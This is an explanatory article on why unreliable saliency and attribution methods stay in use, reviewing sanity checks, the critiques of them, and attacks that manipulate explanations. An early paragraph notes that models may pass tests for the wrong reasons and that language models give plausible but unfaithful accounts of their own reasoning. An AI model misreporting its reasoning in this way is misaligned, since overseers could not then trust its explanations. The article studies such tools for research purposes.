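# Why unreliable interpretability methods stay in use after they are criticised

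## What are saliency and attribution methods, and what makes one unreliable?

Attribution methods score each feature of an input, such as a pixel in a photograph or a word in a review, for its part in a machine learning model's output. When the input is an image, researchers usually draw the scores over it as a heatmap, called a saliency map. Most of these explanations are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces them for a finished model. From 2017 onwards, researchers published evidence that several well-known attribution methods do not reveal what they seem to, but many people kept using them.

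People want such scores because accuracy figures don't show how a model gets its answers. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a text classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on data it had not seen. Attribution scores showed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had picked up a quirk of the dataset. These counts also independently confirm the attribution scores, a check that most users of these methods don't have.

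This worry is sharper for alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend. A model may behave well in every test for reasons that will make it behave badly elsewhere, and researchers can't detect this from its behaviour alone. Asking the model is also unreliable, since language models often give answers that are highly plausible but not faithful to the process behind them, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes. Researchers therefore need other evidence, such as attribution scores or the results of newer tools like sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features at a time). A faulty tool gives them false assurance about how the model will behave outside the tests.

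### Scores and gradients

An image classifier computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$ given an image $x$, and outputs the class with the highest score. The gradient of that score contains one number for each input feature, which measures how fast the score rises or falls when that feature changes very slightly.

The simplest case is a linear model with two features, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, whose gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$ at every input. If $w_1 = 3$, $w_2 = 1$, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 4$, the output is 7. The first feature ranks higher by gradient, because the output is three times as sensitive to it, but the second ranks higher by contribution, because it adds 4 to the output while the first adds 3. Both rankings are correct, since sensitivity and contribution are different quantities. Most attribution methods are designed to extend one of them to deep networks, where the gradient changes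 with the input.

### The methods

Gradient maps are the simplest of these methods. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned that a network behaves roughly like a linear model near a given image, with the gradient as its weights. Their map shows the size of the gradient at each pixel, $|\partial S_c/\partial x_i|$, using the largest value across the colour channels. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network.

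Gradients are unreliable for attribution where a function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. ReLU, a standard part of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore zero, so the model's only feature gets no credit for the output.

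Gradient times input multiplies each input value by its gradient, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c/\partial x_i$, to estimate contribution instead of sensitivity. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) describe it in *Not Just a Black Box* as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. It still fails at the flat spot, where the gradient is zero (2 × 0 is still 0). A pixel with the value zero also always scores zero, so if zero encodes black, the map can never highlight a black ball, even when the network correctly predicts "ball".

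Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, does deal with the flat spot. It starts from a baseline input $x'$, often a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input, collecting gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the average gradient along the path is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the feature scores 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for the baseline, a property called completeness. The 2017 paper also argued that the method is the only one of its kind to satisfy certain axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports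 that other researchers have since found counterexamples to those uniqueness claims, and offers four replacements.

SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, averages the maps $M_c$ of $n$ noisy copies of the same image, and can sit on top of any gradient-based method:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

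Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass. In an ordinary gradient calculation, a signal travels back through a ReLU only if that ReLU was active when the network processed the image. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) also required the signal to be positive. If $f$ is the unit's activity and $R$ the signal arriving from above, the signal that continues downwards is $\mathbf{1}[f>0]\,\mathbf{1}[R>0]\,R$. The resulting pictures are very sharp, but the paper states that they are not true gradients. They also cannot show evidence against a class.

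Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, each responding to some pattern and still roughly keeping its location. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each grid by the average gradient of the class score over its $Z$ cells, add the grids up and keep the positive part:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

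The result is a blurry map, 14 by 14 cells in the networks of the time. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges it to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, with the Guided Backpropagation map to get the detail back.

LIME needs no access to the model's internals. It divides an image into patches, greys out random sets of them, and records the model's output each time. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the original, and uses each patch's coefficient as its score. Ribeiro and colleagues write this as $\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the simple model $g$ imitates the real model $f$ near $x$, $\pi_x$ defines "near", and $\Omega$ penalises complexity in $g$.

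*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which also gives each feature one importance value for one prediction. These values approximate Shapley values, which economists use to share out costs. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when that feature is switched from a baseline to its real value, averaged over every possible order of switching the features one at a time. There are $n!$ orders for $n$ features, so an image with many pixels needs an approximation.

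On the linear model above, with zero as the baseline, gradient maps and SmoothGrad both give $(3, 1)$, while gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all give $(3, 4)$. The methods within each group give different results only when the function is nonlinear. Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM don't apply here because they need types of network layer that this model lacks.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer key

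A heatmap centred on a dog's face looks like a good explanation of the answer "dog" whether or not the network used the face. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model does. They worry most about plausible but unfaithful explanations, as when a judge reads a persuasive but false account of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

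Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats usefulness as a third quality, called utility. Jacovi and Goldberg show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. A user would trust the nicer-looking explanations more and so make better decisions, even though every score would be made up.

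Researchers usually can't check a saliency map against a correct one, because they don't have one. People can't produce it themselves, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they wouldn't need the explanation. Outlines drawn around objects don't show which features the model used, either. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, cite a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A map that highlighted the husky would match the outline perfectly but miss the snow that caused the classifier's mistake.

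The scores are also not uniquely determined by the mathematics. An image with $d$ pixels has $d$ unknown scores and a single output, so infinitely many sets of scores would add up correctly. Even complete knowledge of the model does not always settle which set to choose. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller value and determines the output all along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley averaging splits the credit equally. They call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

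Researchers have therefore used indirect tests. One test deletes the highest-scoring pixels and checks whether the class score drops sharply, but an image with deleted pixels is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated the effects of unusual data, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method. Selvaraju and colleagues compared attribution maps with occlusion maps, which record how the score changes as each patch of the image is covered. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, and they concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than existing methods. The ordering is some evidence for that conclusion, but a correlation of 0.26 is weak, and an occlusion map is itself a kind of attribution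 that also depends on altered images.

Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they judged SmoothGrad partly by whether the highlights fell on the object, which is a test of plausibility. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels in a noisy gradient map might be central to the network's decision, in which case a cleaner picture would be less faithful.

Even without an answer key, we often know how a faithful map should not behave. For instance, it should not look the same after someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers. It is therefore much easier to show that a method fails than to show that it works, and Sun still counts reliable evaluation among the field's open challenges.

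### Four different charges

The evidence against attribution methods supports four charges, which people often confuse. The most basic is that a map does not depend on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp transitions in an image without a model or training data. Some of the pictures were strikingly similar. A map that does not depend on the model carries no information about what the network has learned, and the paper's randomisation tests can detect this fault.

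A map can also be unstable, meaning that it changes a great deal when the input changes imperceptibly and the model's answer stays the same. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the gradient at a single pixel while adding noise too faint for a person to see. The gradient swung sharply even though the network classified every image correctly. The plain gradient does depend on the model, yet an edge detector, which ignores the model completely, would be more stable. The method is not obviously to blame for the instability, since a jagged map is accurate if the network's score really is that jagged.

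Manipulation requires someone who wants a particular saliency map. That person can alter the image. The review by Wang and colleagues describes attacks in which two pictures look identical and get the same prediction but have very different saliency maps. The person can also train a new model that copies the old one's predictions but yields different explanations. Manipulation matters a great deal when a company is showing maps to an auditor, but much less when a researcher is examining her own network, because she has no reason to fool herself.

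The last criticism is that maps do not help people with a task. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can fail to help, because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, nobody can take in the weights of hundreds or thousands of features. An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers maps from two networks that had given the same correct answer, and asked them to rate which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, the workers favoured the more accurate network by 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, although both methods later failed the randomisation tests. The maps may have helped because the two networks had different architectures. Adebayo and colleagues note that a map can reflect a network's architecture even if it does not depend on the learned weights.

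A method should be called unreliable only for a specified purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that looking for counterexamples is unproductive, because every explanation is an approximation and so every method will be wrong somewhere. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. This is a fair objection to rejecting a method over a single odd case, but it has less force against a method whose maps barely change when the whole network does. Adebayo and colleagues offer a workable rule, which is to reject a method for a task if its output stays the same under changes that the task depends on.

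### What counts as persistence

Persistence here means the continued use of a method for a purpose that a published critique rules out. A citation alone does not count as persistence, because a paper may cite Guided Backpropagation to criticise it, to list it among related work or to compare a new method with it.

An unreliable saliency map can be used harmlessly if the result doesn't depend on the map explaining the network. Simonyan and colleagues also used gradient maps to find objects in images, and entered the procedure in a 2013 competition. Its error rate was 46.4%, against the winner's 29.9%, though it had not been trained on any object locations. This use can be judged by whether the box is in the right place, even if the map doesn't explain the network. But when a medical researcher prints a Guided Backpropagation map over a scan as evidence that a network has learned to look at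 the tumour, the map's reliability matters, because that conclusion depends on the learned weights.

To count as persistence, a method must also be used for a purpose that the criticism applies to. If the only criticism of a method is that an adversary could manipulate it, running it on one's own network is not persistence. This narrow definition makes persistence hard to count, because someone has to read each paper to find out what the saliency map was for. Raw citation totals will overstate it.

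## What did the sanity checks show, and how well have they held up?

Adebayo and colleagues ran two kinds of randomisation test in 2018 to see whether saliency maps would change. In one they replaced a network's weights with random numbers, and in the other they trained networks on random labels.

### How the tests work

In the cascading test, they replaced the weights of a trained network's output layer with random numbers and drew the saliency map again. Then they randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no learned weights remained. In a layer-by-layer version, they randomised a single layer and left the others as trained, to see how much a map depended on that layer alone.

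The largest network was Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. Its top five guesses include the right class 93.9% of the time. The team randomised it block by block, in 17 steps. They repeated the tests on two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, which they trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The results did not depend on whether the random weights came from a bell curve or a uniform distribution.

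For the label test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 3, and trained the small networks until they got more than 95% of the training examples right. The networks could only do this by memorising the examples, and they did no better than chance on new images. The researchers then compared these networks' attribution maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. If a method gives the same map for both, it can't be explaining how the network relates digits to labels, because the network trained on shuffled labels never learned such a relation.

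The researchers measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. Two used Spearman's rank correlation, which checks whether the maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance, calculated with and without the signs of the scores. For the photographs, they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch, and a measure of whether edges run in the same directions. To calibrate the measures, they compared real attribution maps for 50 images with pure Gaussian noise, and all four scores were within 0.005 of zero. This is reassuring about the measures, but as critics later pointed out, it also means that a method that output random numbers would pass the test perfectly.

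### The results

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the weights did, so they passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps changed little when the team randomised the higher layers. Guided Grad-CAM takes its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation, so it is unsurprising that both failed. For a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, the team described the Guided Backpropagation maps from the trained network and from one with completely random weights as "virtually indistinguishable".

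In an erratum in the code repository, *sanity checks saliency*, the team later withdrew its statement that Guided Backpropagation is completely invariant to the weights. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug in the 2018 code had kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the lower layers were randomised. Randomising those layers does distort the Guided Backpropagation map. The team maintained that the map is still invariant to the higher layers, and that even a completely random network produces a map that looks very like the input.

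For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result of the sanity check depends on whether one keeps the signs of the scores. Both methods multiply the input by some kind of gradient, and changing the weights leaves the input the same. Take four pixels with the values (0, 0, 5, 6), where the zeros are black background. Gradients of (2, 1, 3, −2) give scores of (0, 0, 15, −12). Replacing them with random gradients of (−1, 3, −2, 3) changes the scores to (0, 0, −10, 18). If the signs are ignored, both maps show two bright pixels on a black background and have a rank correlation of 0.78, but the correlation is −1 when the signs are kept. Adebayo and colleagues ran a larger version of this experiment, multiplying real images by random vectors, and found that the input dominated the product.

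Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, report that Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, reran the cascading test with signed scores and found that their method passed. Later papers disagree about which methods failed the original test. Sixt and colleagues say the 2018 paper reported that only Guided Backpropagation failed, while Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, count gradient times input among the failures. In practice, the result depends on how the user draws the map. If she plots absolute values, as people often do to get a cleaner picture, much of what she sees is the input.

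### Why the maps look like edge detection

Adebayo and colleagues also worked out why some saliency maps resemble the output of an edge detector. They considered a network with a single 3 × 3 filter $w$, a ReLU, and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel is then a sum of filter weights, counting only those positions nearby where the ReLU is active:

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

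Each $a$ is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area, such as a clear sky, the pattern of active positions is the same everywhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes, and the gradient changes with it. This happens with any filter, including a random one, so a map can show an object's outline even if the network has learned nothing. People tend to take the outline as confirmation that the network relied on the object.

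Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why Guided Backpropagation reproduces the input image. They begin with a network with random weights that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer. A filter $w$ responds to an image patch $y$ if $w \cdot y > 0$. The Guided Backpropagation map at that patch is the sum of the filters that responded, each multiplied by $\max(V, 0)$, where $V$ is the weight connecting the filter's response to the output.

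Random filters point in all directions. The ones that respond to a patch are the half that point roughly towards it, and when they are averaged their sideways components cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,\mathbf{1}[w\cdot y>0]\,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

Here $c$ is the standard deviation of the weights. The average filter is therefore a copy of the patch, apart from its contrast. The multipliers $\max(V,0)$ are never negative, so they can't cancel these copies, and the patches together reproduce the image whichever class the user asks about. In a plain gradient map, $V$ keeps its sign. Positive and negative weights are equally common in a random network, so the filters cancel and leave noise, as they should when the network has learned nothing.

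The copy is good only if there are enough filters to average over, and smaller patches need fewer. For patches of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, each unit takes the whole image as input, and averaging works far less well. 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters. So the sharpness that makes Guided Backpropagation attractive comes from the ReLU on the backward pass and the small filters, neither of which is related to the network's decision.

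Training only partly changes this. The first layer of a trained network mostly detects edges, so patches without edges drop out of the map, and later convolutional layers filter out more. Nie and colleagues call the result partial image recovery. When they loaded the trained weights of VGG-16, an image classifier, up to its last group of convolutional layers and left the rest random, the map looked almost the same as the fully trained network's. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed. Across 10,000 images, computing the maps for a different class also changed the gradient map much more than the Guided Backpropagation map.

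### Other methods with the same fault

Guided Backpropagation is one of several methods that replace the gradient with a modified backward pass. Another is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the class score backward through the layers to the pixels. Sixt and colleagues tested eight such methods and found that only DeepLIFT, which compares the input with a reference input, depended properly on the later layers.

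They traced much of the problem to a popular rule that passes back only positive contributions. Under this rule, each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix $Z^+$ with no negative entries. Suppose that every layer has two units, and that each unit passes 70% of its score to the unit directly below it and 30% to the other one. If the scores for "cat" start as (1, 0) and those for "dog" as (0, 1), one layer down they are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). Five layers down they are (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505), so the two maps are nearly identical.

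Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, $C = c\,\gamma^{\top}$. For any starting scores $v$, $Cv = (\gamma^{\top}v)\,c$, which always points in the direction $c$. The choice of class can therefore only make the whole map brighter or darker, or flip its sign, and software removes the difference in brightness by rescaling the map before displaying it. DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because it lets positive and negative scores influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that feature, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods.

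They checked the theory on 200 images per network. For the methods that converge, the map for the correct class and the map for a random class had an SSIM very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. In a photograph of a Persian cat and a spaniel, LRP with the positive-only rule gave practically the same map for "cat" and for "dog". The rank-one theorem doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation, because its backward ReLU makes the calculation nonlinear, but that method's maps were just as insensitive to the class.

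Sixt and colleagues concede that this may not matter for every use. Böhle and colleagues had used LRP to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features can be predictive on their own and there is no second object to confuse with the first. A more recent paper, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), argues that the existing theories describe known behaviour without predicting anything new. It proposes that these maps represent the input information the network uses, instead of scoring each input, and notes that such methods have detected spurious correlations. That is compatible with the earlier theory, since a map that depends on the convolutional layers can show that a network responds to a watermark, even if it can't show which class the watermark supports.

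### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images confounded the 2018 experiments. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so if a random network responds to anything, it responds to the digit. A faithful method should therefore highlight the digit for both the random and the trained network, and the maps would match even though nothing was wrong with the method. ImageNet photographs, which mostly have one centred object, may have a similar problem.

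In causal terms, the task $T$ influences both the trained model and the images on which the maps are compared. Yona and Greenfeld therefore define the effect of the model on the map as an average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t \mid X=x)$$

The original test compared saliency maps from trained and random networks using only natural tasks. A later study added artificial tasks in which the correct map should differ from that of a random network. In one, the network had to decide whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle, and the network learned to name either the digit or the shape. In a third, each image was a pair of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. On all of these tasks, Guided Backpropagation and plain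 gradients both highlighted the right part of the image and gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks.

These experiments refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the model, but they don't show that it explains a particular decision. The espresso network had learned to ignore baboons, so its convolutional layers had probably stopped responding to them, and in that case Nie and colleagues would expect a baboon to drop out of the map. The harder test is a picture with two objects that the network recognises, like the cat and the spaniel, and the modified methods' maps of such a picture barely change with the class. An average over tasks can also hide the fact that the effect is zero on the task a user cares about.

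Binder and colleagues started from a conflict between the randomisation test and a test that covers parts of an image. Using 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, they took the 30 regions of each image that a method scored highest, covered them with patches from a blurred copy, and measured how fast the class score fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified the important regions substantially better than plain gradients, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients did, but Guided Backpropagation does worse than all three in the randomisation test. Most of the team had helped to invent LRP and so had an interest in the outcome, but their main arguments are mathematical and anyone can check them.

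One argument concerns noise. For two map patches $A$ and $B$, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ a small constant. If one of the maps is random noise, the covariance is about zero and the similarity is close to zero too, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave rather like noise. A gradient map may therefore score well because it is sensitive to what the network learned, or because it is noisy, and the test can't distinguish the two.

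They also argue that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, no later layer can respond to it, whatever that layer's weights, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, and random weights connect both to a unit above. If the strong group pushes that unit up, the chance that the weak group pushes it up at least as much is only about 3%. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, randomising one late layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals, and a faithful map should reflect that.

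Binder and colleagues accept the principle behind the tests. They conclude that the similarity score can show whether randomisation has any effect on a map, but can't rank methods that pass. In the preprint they called the test "often overestimated", but in the abstract of the 2023 conference version they wrote, more mildly, that it "can be overinterpreted". Their occlusion results are also limited because, as they acknowledge, a partly blurred image is not a normal input. On photographs of single objects, a method could also do well at occlusion just by finding the strongly activated regions, because these matter for almost any class.

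Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, to remove the advantage of noisy methods. Gradient-based methods did worse as a result, but the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The other version drops similarity measures altogether. It calculates the entropy $\xi$ of the scores in a map, a measure of disorder, before and after randomising the whole network:

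$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map and $\hat{e}$ is the map from the random network. If the original map is faithful, the random network's map should be more disordered, so $q$ should be positive. By this measure Guided Backpropagation ranks above the gradient methods, which reverses the 2018 order.

The evidence is too weak to treat the new ranking as a correction of the old one. Hedström and colleagues included random scores as a control. These should have ranked last, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked below them. They also rated the reliability of each test on a scale from 0 to 1. The entropy test scored 0.74 at best, compared with 0.60 for the original test in the same setting, and for one group of methods on VGG-16 the two were almost equal, at 0.651 and 0.650. Every method's output changed to some degree when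 the network did, so all the methods pass the yes-or-no test that Binder and colleagues recommend.

### Which verdicts survive

The claim that Guided Backpropagation's maps are nearly independent of the layers that choose between classes still stands, but the strongest version of the 2018 result, that the method ignores the model, is false. The best evidence for the narrower claim comes from Nie and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues, who kept a trained network fixed, produced maps for two different classes and found them nearly identical. Objections to the order of randomisation don't apply, because these experiments didn't randomise the network, and SSIM's bias towards noise can't explain a similarity close to 1. But noise could exaggerate how sensitive plain gradients are to the class, so the evidence against Guided Backpropagation is stronger than the evidence for plain gradients.

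The criticism therefore applies when someone uses a Guided Backpropagation map to show why a network diagnosed a tumour instead of a cyst, but not when a researcher uses it to see which patterns get through the convolutional layers. The same is true of LRP with the positive-only rule, but not of every version, because the simplest one is equivalent to gradient times input in many ReLU networks and doesn't converge. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the 2018 result justifies little more than a warning about unsigned maps.

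None of the later work supports ranking methods by how much their maps change. Adebayo and colleagues did not propose such a ranking, and described their paper as a stepping stone "rather than a verdict on existing methods". A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, also thought the tests were useful as initial checks but not as the ultimate measure of quality. Later work sometimes leaves out these qualifications. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists Guided Backpropagation in a table of failure modes as its example of "sanity-check failure". That label is fair when the method is used to explain why a model chose one class over another, but it is too broad when no purpose is stated.

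### What a pass is worth

Passing the sanity checks proves little, since a random number generator can pass them too. Sixt and colleagues point to a stricter version of the deletion test, by Hooker and colleagues, which retrains the network on the altered images so that their unfamiliarity can't explain a drop in accuracy. On this test, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did equally badly, and worse than random scores.

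Grad-CAM is a clearer case, because it passed in 2018 and has a fault visible in its formula. It averages the gradient over all positions in a grid before multiplying by the activations. Suppose a grid has two cells with activations (4, 1), and the gradients of the class score are (1, −1). The average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the grid a weight of zero and the map is blank. But the left cell contributes 4 × 1 = 4 to the score, which is strong evidence for the class, and the right cell contributes 1 × (−1) = −1, which is weak evidence against it. Randomising the weights would change the gradients and probably produce a different map, so the sanity check would not catch this fault.

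Draelos and Carin propose HiResCAM, which leaves out the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

$$\sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

The symbol $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication. On the example it gives (4, −1). If a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the class score is $S_c = w \cdot A + b$, where $b$ is a constant. The gradient is then $w$, so HiResCAM lists the exact terms that the network adds up. This guarantee covers cells of the last grid, not pixels, because each cell draws on a large part of the image.

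Draelos and Carin measured the difference by training variants of two standard networks on photographs of 20 kinds of object. The average distance between the Grad-CAM map and the true contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. For HiResCAM it was zero, which the proof already guaranteed. They also showed online workers 250 pairs of maps without saying which method had produced which map. For most kinds of object, the workers judged the Grad-CAM highlights to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, they judged the Grad-CAM highlight larger 71% of the time and the HiResCAM one larger 14% of the time. So the less faithful method looked more convincing. In chest scans, Grad-CAM made it seem that a network had detected lung problems from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

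The criticism doesn't apply to every use of Grad-CAM. ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet average each grid over all positions before the final layer. This makes the gradient the same in every cell, so Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging it. At the last convolutional layer of these networks, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps, and Draelos and Carin had to remove the networks' averaging step from their ResNet and DenseNet to make the methods differ. For networks with several fully connected layers at the end, such as VGG-16, neither method has a guarantee. Anyone counting papers that use Grad-CAM despite this critique therefore has to check which network and layer each paper used.

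## Can a saliency map change when the model's behaviour does not?

The randomisation tests change a model and check whether its saliency maps change too. Other critics looked for cases where the maps change but the model's answers stay the same. Such cases are a problem for anyone who treats a map as an explanation of the answer.

### Moving the zero point

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant to every input and adjusted the network to cancel it. For example, the model $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ with weights $w = (2, -1)$ and bias $b = 0$ outputs 1 for the input (1, 1). If we add (3, 0) to every input, this one becomes (4, 1), and changing the bias to −6 keeps the output at 8 − 1 − 6 = 1. The output for every other input also stays the same, because the new bias subtracts exactly what the shift adds. The gradient is still (2,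 −1), but gradient times input changes from (2, −1) to (8, −1), so the first feature now seems to matter eight times as much as the second instead of twice as much.

A constant shift in the input can also be offset in a deep network by changing only the first layer's biases. One test used a network that classifies handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. The original network took images with black coded as 0 and white as 1, and the adjusted network took the same images with black coded as −1 and white as 0. The two networks gave the same answers, and their gradient maps and Guided Backpropagation maps were identical. The maps from gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero all changed. SmoothGrad's maps changed whenever the method it was applied to produced different maps for the two networks.

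After the shift, the white strokes of a digit have the value 0, so gradient times input gives them a score of zero, and only the background can get a nonzero score. Integrated Gradients with a black image as its baseline was unaffected, because the value for black had shifted with all the others. In the worked example, too, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (3, 0) brings back the scores (2, −1). The problem comes from assuming that zero means nothing is there, without checking what zero stands for in the data.

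Kindermans and colleagues then designed a shift that made the map for one digit show a hand-drawn cat. Integrated Gradients with the black baseline also failed under this shift. Of the methods that divide up the output, only PatternAttribution, which works out its reference point from the statistics of the data, remained reliable. The researchers note that normalising the data first would have protected many of the methods against these shifts, though not against every possible transformation. People would notice a cat in a heatmap, but they might well miss a similar distortion in the scores for a sound recording.

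Passing this test proves little, since Guided Backpropagation passes it despite its failure in the randomisation tests.

### Nearly identical images with different maps

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, left the network alone and altered the image. For an image $x$ with attribution map $I(x)$, they searched for a change $\delta$ that made the new map as different as possible:

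$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested whether small changes to an image could alter its saliency map without changing the predicted class. No pixel could change by more than a fixed limit, $\varepsilon$. The tests used 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, a small ImageNet classifier, had classified correctly, and covered plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. One version of the attack lowered the scores of the map's top pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as it could, and a third concentrated the scores in a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the third attack moved the highlight to a cloud above the truck, and the network still classified the image as "trailer truck". Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the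 three methods to attack, but the attacks changed its maps too.

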